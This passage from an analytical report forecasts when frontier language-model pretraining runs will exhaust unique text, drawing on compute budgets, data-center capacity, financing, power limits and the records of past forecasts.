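Training runs longer than about nine months stop being worthwhile. Within that limit, Colossus 2 is slightly too small to finish the four-epoch run, but Hyperion could finish it easily. Neither could finish the largest run in that time. Colossus 2 is also shared, because Anthropic rents part of it.

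Gigawatt-scale data centers take about 2.1 years to build, so construction on most of the sites that will matter in 2028 must already have begun. If none of them is larger than Hyperion, the record for a single site will double about every 11 months until January 2028, compared with every seven months since 2024.

A developer could also split a run between sites, with each site processing part of every batch of text and exchanging parameter updates with the others. This is harder for sparse models because the links between sites have to carry updates for the inactive experts as well as the active ones. Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra in several data centers at once, but by outside estimates that run used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 1/300 as much as the four-epoch run.

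A leading developer has more computing capacity across all its sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, after quadrupling its computing power in each of the previous two years. Another year at that pace would give it about 7 million, and the four-epoch run would use more than a third of them for six months. Chips are not especially scarce at this scale. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, so four such quarters would supply enough chips for the run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

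### What the leading developers spend

OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic's spending reached an annualized rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

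Revenue has kept up so far. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the two companies' combined annualized revenue at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. Growth then slowed. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, when it reached $17 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had barely changed in two months.

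Anthropic also has plenty of cash. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that, based on its share prospectus, the company has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion, enough to pay for the four-epoch run almost 12 times. But Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that it has also committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all on compute and infrastructure. Some of the contracts last up to 20 years. Spread evenly over ten years, the commitments would come to about $90 billion a year, more than twice the current rate.

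### How much of it goes to one run

Only a small part of this money goes to final runs, which train the models that companies release. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the final runs of its released models cost about $0.5 billion, or 10%. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. Final runs also made up less than half of research computing at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers.

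Developers then have to divide their chips between research and serving customers. Of the money Z.ai spent on research computing and serving in the first half of 2025, 95% went to research. At MiniMax the share was 79% over the first three quarters, and at Anthropic it was about 60% for the year, based on Epoch AI's breakdown of company accounts and press reports. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two. This suggests that research gets a smaller share as a company gains users, although four companies are too few to establish a trend.

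If half of the compute goes to research and a tenth of that goes to final runs, then

budget for final runs ≈ annual compute spending × 0.5 × 0.1

For OpenAI in 2026, this gives $2.5 billion, enough for about 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP if OpenAI spent it all on one model. That is more than three times the central one-pass limit for a sparse model.

Actual runs may be much smaller. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which costs less than $0.2 billion even on H100s at rental prices, or about 0.5% of its annualized compute spending. Its largest run may have cost more. Still, the gap between the cost of most runs and total compute spending suggests that they were small by choice rather than for lack of money.

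*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* describes a similar choice. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI probably used a smaller final run for GPT-5 because it was under strong market pressure and a larger run would have taken longer. Meanwhile, OpenAI's research computing budget was growing from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had worked out how to scale up the later stages of training.

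These choices make it risky to extrapolate from the cost of past runs. Epoch AI finds that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI's $0.5 billion in 2024 would become $21 billion in 2027, $75 billion in 2028 and $900 billion in 2030. The 2030 figure is 18 times OpenAI's total planned compute spending for 2026. Spending on final runs cannot grow faster than total compute spending for long. The trend is also based on little data about the leading companies' runs after early 2025.

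### Why total capital spending is the wrong number

Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. A cluster that can perform 10²⁷ FLOP in six months costs $6 billion to purchase. At that price, $1 trillion would buy enough hardware for a six-month run of 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is enough for 20 epochs over the central text supply at 150 tokens per parameter. The estimate based on OpenAI's budget is nearly 50 times smaller.

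Most of the difference arises because the chips are divided among many companies and uses, so no developer can devote all of them to one model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Google divides its chips among its own models, its advertising and recommendation systems, and cloud customers, some of whom compete with it. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show people.

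Capital spending also pays for buildings that will open later and for several years of use, while one run takes only a few months. It helps predict how many chips will be available for rent, but a forecast of one run's budget should start from one developer's annual compute bill.

### How long spending can keep growing

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov argues that the recent growth has to end. He calculates that the computing power of frontier training systems has grown about 3.55-fold a year, while their cost has grown 2.35-fold. Once developers can no longer increase spending, computing power can grow only as fast as chips improve, which he puts at 1.4-fold a year. Training compute might increase 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. He expects this slowdown by about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success.

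One commenter replied that Nvidia's profit margins should shrink when demand growth slows, making the same systems cheaper. Nesov answered that removing the margins could cut costs by at most about 60%. That one-time saving equals less than three years of progress at 1.4-fold a year. Another commenter estimated growth from chip supply instead, with production rising 1.3-fold a year and chips improving 1.2-fold. Computing power would then grow 1.56-fold a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22. Growth would still slow in both cases, but by less.

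Events since Nesov wrote in 2025 have weakened the near-term part of his argument. He considered a $140 billion system in 2028 borderline plausible. Anthropic alone now has almost that much cash and several times as much in commitments, though it has spread them over many sites and years. The $770 billion system he describes for 2030 would still need revenue to grow several times over.

Developers may be able to cover part of the cost by borrowing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the loans behind a $50 billion expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. A separate company is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of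 the protected debt pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion is unprotected and would be repaid last, but lenders still accepted it at 8.5%. Developers of five data centers borrowed another $15.2 billion, with Google backing part of the rent.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The case supports that conclusion for a developer whose suppliers will share the risk, but the conclusion is less certain for the late 2020s. Broadcom and its lenders describe the deal as the start of a platform for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At this project's cost of up to $45 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost up to $900 billion, and some of the companies giving guarantees have less spare cash than before. Epoch AI projected in June that the capital spending of five large cloud companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

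Other people in the industry already see money as the main bottleneck. The Information makes that case alongside a panel of executives from CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, which rent out AI chips. It multiplies a cost of up to $50 billion per gigawatt by McKinsey's projection of 156 gigawatts by 2030, for a total approaching $7 trillion. Smaller cloud companies may well struggle to borrow while the leading developers do not. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes a different danger for the leading developers, whose payments are fixed for years while their customers can leave at any time.

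Epoch AI's view of the longer term is close to Nesov's. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share will reach about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the whole industry. To sustain fourfold growth, worldwide capital spending would have to more than double every year from about $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. The two positions are therefore compatible. Credit is probably available for the runs of 2027 and 2028, but much less certain for those of 2030.

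### Power and memory

Chip supply may limit developers more than money does. Memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors, held back AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The total computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a developer that wants to grow faster than that has to buy chips that would otherwise have gone to someone else.

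Sources disagree more about power. According to a summary of an interview, *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects a severe memory shortage but no serious problem with electricity, because the United States can add about 20 gigawatts a year. A Stanford course page lists energy as the current bottleneck, with capacity growing only 15% a year. The four-epoch run needs about 2.5 gigawatts, which looks manageable on either view. The 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP run needs 8 gigawatts, or 40% of the annual additions Patel cites, unless newer chips reduce its power use.

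Large developers are nevertheless planning for that scale. OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. 22V Research (2026) reports that Broadcom expects demand from Anthropic of 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028. To carry out the largest run, a developer with 12 gigawatts would have to give it two-thirds of its capacity for six months.

### Whether a lower loss is worth billions

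Suppose a developer can either train a sparse model for one epoch on 100 trillion tokens, for $0.7 billion, or train a model four times larger for four epochs on the same tokens, for $11 billion. The second option costs about $10 billion more and uses 16 times the compute. Repetition wastes 7% of that compute, so the larger run is equivalent to using about 15 times the compute on fresh text. Reducible loss falls by 36% if it shrinks with the sixth root of compute. Total loss falls by about 13% if ten times the compute lowers it by 11%.

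The developer could spend the same $10 billion on serving customers. Anthropic earned about $2 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, as Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, points out. That compute included research, so the return on serving alone was probably higher, but $2 is a reasonable figure for extra capacity that might attract less eager customers. What the better model has to earn depends on whether chips are scarce:

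1. If customers want more than the developer can serve, the $10 billion would bring in $20 billion of revenue. The better model has to match that through higher prices, because there are no spare chips for more users.
2. If the developer already has enough chips for its customers, extra serving capacity earns almost nothing, and the run only has to recover its own $10 billion. Serving costs half of each extra dollar of revenue, so this again takes $20 billion in sales.

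For a company with $100 billion in annual revenue, the better model would have to raise sales by about a fifth for one year, which seems achievable. On OpenAI's code test, loss fell by 16% between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so a 13% fall could be a substantial improvement, although code and web text are not directly comparable. A developer that falls behind may also lose existing customers.

The next step up looks much worse. Going from four epochs to seven, at 60 tokens per parameter, raises the cost from $11 billion to $35 billion. The reducible loss would fall from 64% of its one-pass level to between 54% and 58%, depending on which repetition law is right. The extra $24 billion would therefore remove 6 to 10 percentage points, compared with 36 for the first $10 billion. Even with unlimited fresh text, the same compute would only bring the loss down to 52%, so most of the poor return comes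 from ordinary diminishing returns to scale rather than from repetition.

Reinforcement learning is probably the stronger competitor for the money. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher on capability, while o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with no change in loss. OpenAI has not published what either improvement cost, so outsiders can't calculate the return per dollar. As long as reinforcement learning keeps producing gains as large as o1's, a developer has good reason to fund it first.

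But a pretrained model can support several products. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4o and o3, which came out almost a year apart. If a data-constrained run supports three successive products, each has to bring in only a third of the extra revenue, and each round of reinforcement learning starts from a stronger model. This makes the four-epoch run more attractive to a developer that expects to keep the same pretrained model for a year or more.

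The calculation is sensitive to the price of chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that developers often have to buy capacity before they know how much demand there will be. Anthropic's third-quarter costs included $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, at prices well above those of its long-term deals. A developer that uses chips for training then has to rent expensive replacements to serve customers. If the replacements cost 50% more than the central price, the extra $10 billion becomes $15 billion. The model then has to bring in at least $30 billion, assuming serving still costs half of revenue.

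### Budgets for a single run

Each budget in the table is one leading developer's annual compute spending multiplied by the share that goes to its largest final run. The budgets are amortized costs in 2026 dollars and exclude experiments and reinforcement learning.

| Case | Share of compute spending | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Central | 5% | $5 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
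| High | 10% | $15 billion | $35 billion | $100 billion |

In the low case, compute spending levels off at $100 billion a year, and developers still prefer small final runs. Even 1% of that spending, or $1 billion, is about twice what a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost Anthropic in 2026.

In the central case, annual compute spending is $100 billion in 2027, $200 billion in 2028 and $400 billion in 2030. The 2027 value is roughly what OpenAI would pay if its capacity grew from 5.5 to 12 gigawatts during the year and each gigawatt cost $12 billion a year, the rate implied by a $60 billion five-year contract. The slower growth after 2028 is based on Nesov's and Epoch AI's reasoning about the limits on spending. The final run's share stays at 5%, which assumes that the largest run gets most of the money for final runs.

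Spending in the high case reaches $150 billion, $350 billion and $1 trillion. The 2027 budget would buy six months of compute at more than two sites the size of Colossus 2, so the developer would probably have to split the run between data centers. The 2030 budget would cover about six months on Nesov's $770 billion system, and one company would be spending as much on compute as the world now spends on AI infrastructure in a year.

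## Estimating the date, and how earlier forecasts have held up

A frontier run that needs more than 100 trillion unique tokens is probably due in 2027. The largest runs reach the repetition limit around the end of 2029 if training compute grows fivefold a year, or in 2031 if it grows threefold. Both dates come from the same formula:

years to the event = log(compute needed ÷ compute of the largest current run) ÷ log(annual growth factor)

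If compute grows fivefold a year, a twofold error in either compute figure moves the date by only five months. An error in the growth rate matters more for distant events, because it affects the time needed to close the whole gap between the two figures.

### How large current runs are

Developers rarely disclose how much compute a model took, so forecasts have to start from an estimate. Anthropic narrowed that estimate in December 2026 by stating that most Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN, the company clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders often overestimate the compute behind Claude. California and New York both use 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold in their AI safety laws, which may be why Anthropic chose that number.

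Anthropic had made a similar statement before. Willison (2025) quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who says the company told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. Almost two years later, most of those models were still below 10²⁶ FLOP.

Outsiders had guessed much higher. An estimate on the LessWrong page *My picture of the present in AI* put the training compute of Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud at about 10²⁷ FLOP each. It assumed that a company with 1–2 gigawatts of computing capacity in late 2025 would give 300 megawatts to one pretraining run. 300 megawatts can power about 200,000 H100s, which at 40% utilization perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ 8-bit operations in three months. The arithmetic is sound, but the 300 megawatts is a guess about how a company divides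 its chips. Anthropic's statement doesn't rule out the estimate, since Mythos could be one of the exceptions.

Nesov lowered his guesses after the disclosure. The table compares his new guesses with the ones he made earlier in 2026. The token counts use his old ratio of 120 tokens per parameter and his new one of 60, although he gave the new ratio only for the Opus models, one tier below Fable.

| Run | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
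|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 models | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 77 trillion tokens | 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 27 trillion tokens |
| Largest models of 2026, such as Claude Fable 5 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 160 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 55 trillion tokens |
| Anthropic's next large run, due to start in January 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 350 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 120 trillion tokens |

The compute estimates fell about fourfold in each row, but the hardware estimates fell less. For Opus, Nesov now assumes the equivalent of 25,000 H100s instead of 50,000, and 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic, which halves the number of operations each chip performs. The estimated cost of the run falls only by half, because it depends on the number of chips. The amount of text needed depends on the number of operations, regardless of precision, so that estimate has to reflect the full fourfold drop in compute.

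A reasonable starting point is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2026, with a range from 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷. The middle value rests on one well-informed outsider's guess about one company. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX may have trained larger models.

### Whether fivefold growth survives the disclosure

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. The delays calculated above use its 2024 estimate, which was fourfold a year. Epoch last updated the fivefold figure a month before Anthropic's statement.

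The new starting point fits that trend badly. Nesov estimated in *Slowdown After 2028* that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If compute rose from that level in March 2023 to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2026, it grew only 2.3-fold a year. He also put GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, both trained in 2024, at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all these guesses are right, Anthropic's largest model of mid-2026 used no more compute than its competitors' models from early 2025.

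There are still good reasons to expect faster growth. The trend follows whichever companies train the largest models, and Anthropic may not have been one of them. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. With chips improving 1.49-fold a year, that buys 4.5 to 6 times as much computing each year. If the January run does use 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, it will be five times the size of Fable's run from about a year earlier.

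The disclosure is therefore stronger evidence against fivefold growth in 2025 and 2026 than against developers being able to achieve it next. Threefold growth is a sensible slower case, in which developers keep using most of their new compute for other things.

Growth could also start fast and then slow. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reconstructed OpenAI's research compute since 2018 and extended it with the company's own spending projections. In the resulting path, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028, then more slowly. They used this path to forecast the length of software task that an AI agent can complete with 50% reliability. The slowdown moved the forecast date for month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033, with smaller delays for shorter tasks that agents could complete before growth slowed.

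The same happens with text. If training compute grows fivefold until the end of 2028 and then 2.1-fold a year, as the central budget and cheaper chips would allow, the date of the four-epoch run doesn't change, but the repetition limit is reached about nine months later, in mid-2030.

### The assembled forecast

The dates below are original calculations from the central estimates above: 100 trillion unique tokens, 60 tokens per parameter, a repetition limit of seven epochs, and no synthetic text. They assume a budget for one run of $5 billion in 2027, $10 billion in 2028, about $14 billion in 2029 and $20 billion in 2030.

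| | One-pass limit | Four epochs | Repetition limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Amortized cost at 2026 prices | $0.7 billion | $11 billion | $35 billion |
| GB200 chips for six months | 63,000 | 1 million | 3.2 million |
| One site has enough chips | Already | By January 2028 | Early 2029 |
| The central budget covers the cost | Already | 2028 | 2029 |
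| The expected gain justifies the cost | Already | About 2028 | 2030–2032, if ever |
| The largest run gets there at fivefold growth | Spring 2027 | End of 2028 | Late 2029 |
| The largest run gets there at threefold growth | Summer 2027 | Early 2030 | Early 2031 |

The repetition limit of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP is about 163 times the starting point (before rounding). If training compute grows fivefold each year, it reaches that limit log(163) ÷ log(5) = 3.2 years after mid-2026. By 2029, three years of falling compute prices reduce the cost from $35 billion to about $11 billion, which is within the $14 billion budget. The site estimate assumes the largest data center keeps doubling in size every 11 months after Meta's Hyperion reaches its planned size in January 2028.

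The hardest date to estimate is when the expected gain will justify the cost of the run. Removing a percentage point of reducible loss costs roughly ten times as much when going from four epochs to seven as when going from one to four. Cheaper chips alone would take about six years to make up that difference. A developer whose revenue keeps growing could justify the run sooner, and one with a better use for the chips might never train the model this way.

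Synthetic text would make the dates in the last column later. If it adds the equivalent of 50% more unique text, the repetition limit rises to 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP and the cost of reaching it to about $77 billion. At fivefold growth, the largest runs would reach that limit in early 2030. Fivefold growth would also exceed the central budget around the same time, so any later date at that rate assumes higher spending.

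Two checks with different inputs give an idea of how sturdy the table is:

1. With 40 trillion unique tokens and 150 tokens per parameter, the one-pass limit is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of that size costs about $45 million and needs 4,000 GB200s for six months. Many companies can already afford it, so an overtrained model may have used up its developer's text without anyone outside knowing.
2. With 100 trillion tokens, 150 tokens per parameter and nine epochs, the repetition limit is 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That costs about $15 billion at 2026 prices for chips and energy alone, or $21 billion with the rest of the data center. It takes about 2 million B200-class chips for six months. It is 100 times the starting point, so fivefold growth takes 2.9 years and the date is spring 2029, about three months before the one in the table.

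The largest runs could cost more than the table shows. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* finds that moving data within and between chips starts to limit training above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which lies between the four-epoch run and the repetition limit. If this bottleneck cut utilization from 40% to 20%, the run at the repetition limit would cost $70 billion at 2026 prices. Processing much more text between parameter updates might avoid the problem.

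### Which inputs move the date most

The next table shows how changing one input at a time affects the dates for the repetition limit. In the central case, the largest runs reach that limit in late 2029, and the budget covers the cost in 2029. Dates after 2030 are based on the budget continuing to grow as it did from 2028 to 2030. The inputs are listed in order of how far they move the first date.

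| Input | Range | When the largest run gets there | When the budget covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 6 to 2.5 times a year | Spring 2029 to early 2032 | No change |
| Unique tokens | 40 to 300 trillion | Mid-2028 to early 2031 | 2027 to 2032 |
| Useful epochs | 4 to 20 | End of 2028 to end of 2030 | 2028 to 2032 |
| Largest run in mid-2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ to 10²⁶ FLOP | Autumn 2028 to spring 2030 | No change |
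| Multiplier for synthetic text | 1 to 3 | Late 2029 to early 2031 | 2029 to 2032 |
| Tokens per parameter | 150 to 20 | Spring 2029 to early 2030 | 2028 to 2030 |
| Price of 10²⁷ FLOP | $0.5 to $1 billion | No change | 2029 to 2030 |
| Budget for one run | High to low case | No change | 2028 to 2035 |

The budget affects the second date most because in the low case it stays at $1 billion a year, so training runs can grow only as chips get cheaper. People argue about chip lifetimes and rental rates, but halving or doubling the price of computing moves the date by about a year at most.

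The factors rank differently for the one-pass limit, where the text supply matters most. With 40 trillion unique tokens, the limit for a sparse model is 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which the largest run had probably passed by mid-2026. With 300 trillion, the largest run would reach the limit in the second half of 2028. Growth at 2.5-fold instead of fivefold delays the date by only seven months because the limit is so close. Tokens per parameter also matter more than they do at the repetition limit, where a higher ratio allows more epochs, which partly offsets its effect.

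If the errors in the first date are independent, they tend to offset one another, and combining them gives a rough range from 2028 to 2033 for the repetition limit. If every input is wrong in the same direction, the answer runs from "already passed" to about 2041. Neither extreme is believable, but some of the errors do go together:

- A lower starting point usually means slower past growth. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP delays the repetition limit by about eight months, and growth of 2.5-fold delays it by 2.4 years. Together they delay it by 3.6 years, more than the sum, because slow growth stretches the extra distance too.
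- Weak revenue would reduce both the growth of training compute and the budget for a single run. A forecast that lowers only one of them is probably too optimistic.
- Stricter filtering lowers the number of unique tokens but also seems to lower the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Cutting the supply from 100 to 40 trillion reduces the one-pass limit sixfold. If the ratio also fell from 60 to 20, the limit would only halve.
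- Synthetic text is worth more to a developer whose model tolerates repetition badly, so low estimates for epochs go better with high estimates for synthetic text.

The first two make the late end of the range more likely than independent errors would suggest.

### Affordable runs that developers postpone

Anthropic has already postponed a run that it could afford. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers need to slow down enough to steer it safely. Amodei says, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new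 essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

If Nesov's guess is right, this is the 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP run that would need about 120 trillion tokens, slightly more than the central estimate of the supply. It could be the first frontier run to exceed the one-pass limit. It would cost about $1 billion, less than 1% of Anthropic's cash. The six-week delay is small compared with the other uncertainties, since compute growing fivefold a year increases by about 20% in that time.

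A limit on pretraining loss could cause much longer delays. OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. This would restrict the reduction in loss that a data-constrained run is meant to achieve. Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. According to 机器之心, he expects a limit on pretraining alone to push laboratories towards smaller base models with very heavy reinforcement learning. Their supply of text would then last longer, even if they could afford larger pretraining runs.

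Better algorithms give developers another reason to wait. Nesov estimates that new pretraining methods from 2026 are worth about three times the compute. If a developer used them to train the same model with a third of the compute, the text shortage would come about eight months later, assuming compute grows fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that exponential growth will continue until 2030, but lists investor sentiment, regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research among the most credible reasons growth might depart from that trend.

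### How published forecasts have done

Most of these forecasts have not yet been resolved, but their assumptions about 2026 can now be checked. The comparison uses Nesov's revised guess of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest run, so the compute scores depend on that guess.

| Forecast | Prediction | Position in December 2026 | Input furthest off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022 | High-quality text runs out before 2026 | Wrong | Text supply, too low |
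| Villalobos and colleagues, 2024 | Developers use the full stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028 | Open, with token use roughly on track | Tokens per parameter, too low |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP are feasible by 2030 | Open, with hardware ahead and actual runs behind | Growth in the size of runs, too high so far |
| Nesov, December 2024 | Runs of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 | About 17 times too high | Share of hardware given to one run |
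| Nesov, April 2025 | Runs of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 | About 13 times too high | The same, and tokens per parameter |
| Nesov, 2026 | Runs of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 and 6 × 10²⁷ in 2027 | About four times too high for 2026 | Share of hardware, precision and tokens per parameter |

The 2022 forecast was right about demand, since by 2024 the largest datasets had grown to 10 trillion tokens, its estimate of the total stock of high-quality text. Developers then built datasets of 30 and 40 trillion tokens, because filtered web text proved more useful than the forecast had assumed.

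In the 2024 version, Villalobos and colleagues started from datasets of 10 trillion tokens and expected them to grow 2.4-fold a year, which gives 58 trillion in 2026. A training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 60 tokens per parameter processes 55 trillion. The close match is partly luck, because both the compute and the ratio of tokens to parameters are guesses. The forecast's compute estimate looks less accurate. It was 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP for training on the full stock of 400 trillion tokens, which assumes about 20 tokens per parameter. A sparse model at 60 tokens per parameter would need only 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP to process the same stock, and compute growing fivefold a year would reach that level at the end of 2028. The forecast's median date could therefore turn out right even though its compute estimate was three times too high.

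The paper also records that in 2023 Amodei gave a 10% chance that a lack of data would make AI scaling stagnate. This hasn't happened so far, but a single outcome is weak evidence of whether 10% was a good estimate.

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined power, chip production, data and the unavoidable delays in training, and concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. The Decoder reported that power and chip production looked like the biggest obstacles. If training compute had grown fourfold a year from GPT-4, the largest run would have reached about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026, six times the estimated size of the actual largest run. But the Colossus 2 site could perform about 10²⁸ FLOP in six months, so the hardware is well ahead of that trend. Actual runs would have to grow 4.2-fold a year from mid-2026 to reach 2 × 10²⁹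 FLOP by the end of 2030. The forecast is so far holding up well as an estimate of what is feasible, which was its purpose, though it would have been too early as a prediction of what developers would actually train.

Nesov's three forecasts were more specific, which makes their errors easier to find. In December 2024, he expected one-gigawatt training systems to produce models of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026. He thought a shortage of text would not seriously constrain training until 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, assuming 50 trillion tokens repeated five times and 60 tokens per parameter. Repeating the data 15 times, he thought, might raise that limit to 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. These text estimates still look reasonable, but he wrongly assumed that a company with a gigawatt of chips would use all of them for one pretraining run.

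*Slowdown After 2028* made the same assumption and used a higher ratio of tokens to parameters. It calculated that a 2026 model with 240 tokens per parameter would need 400 trillion tokens, whereas the revised guesses imply 55 trillion. Its compute estimate was about 13 times too high and its ratio four times too high. The demand for text grows with the square root of their product, so together the errors made the token estimate about seven times too high. It predicted that text would run out around 2028 or 2029, which is still possible, but the shortage it described for 2026 did not arrive.

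In his 2026 forecast, Nesov assumed a supply of 200 trillion unique tokens, about half of them text, and expected the first shortage in 2027. With the revised compute and ratio, the 2027 run needs only about 120 trillion, and the same supply lasts until 2028. Unlike most other forecasters, he assumes that when a run calls for 4.5 times the available data, the developer would train a model 2.1 times larger for 2.1 epochs instead of repeating the data 4.5 times. Under that rule, even a run of 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2031 would repeat its data fewer than four times. This fits Lovelace and colleagues' finding that larger models with fewer epochs did better, although the larger models would also cost more to serve.
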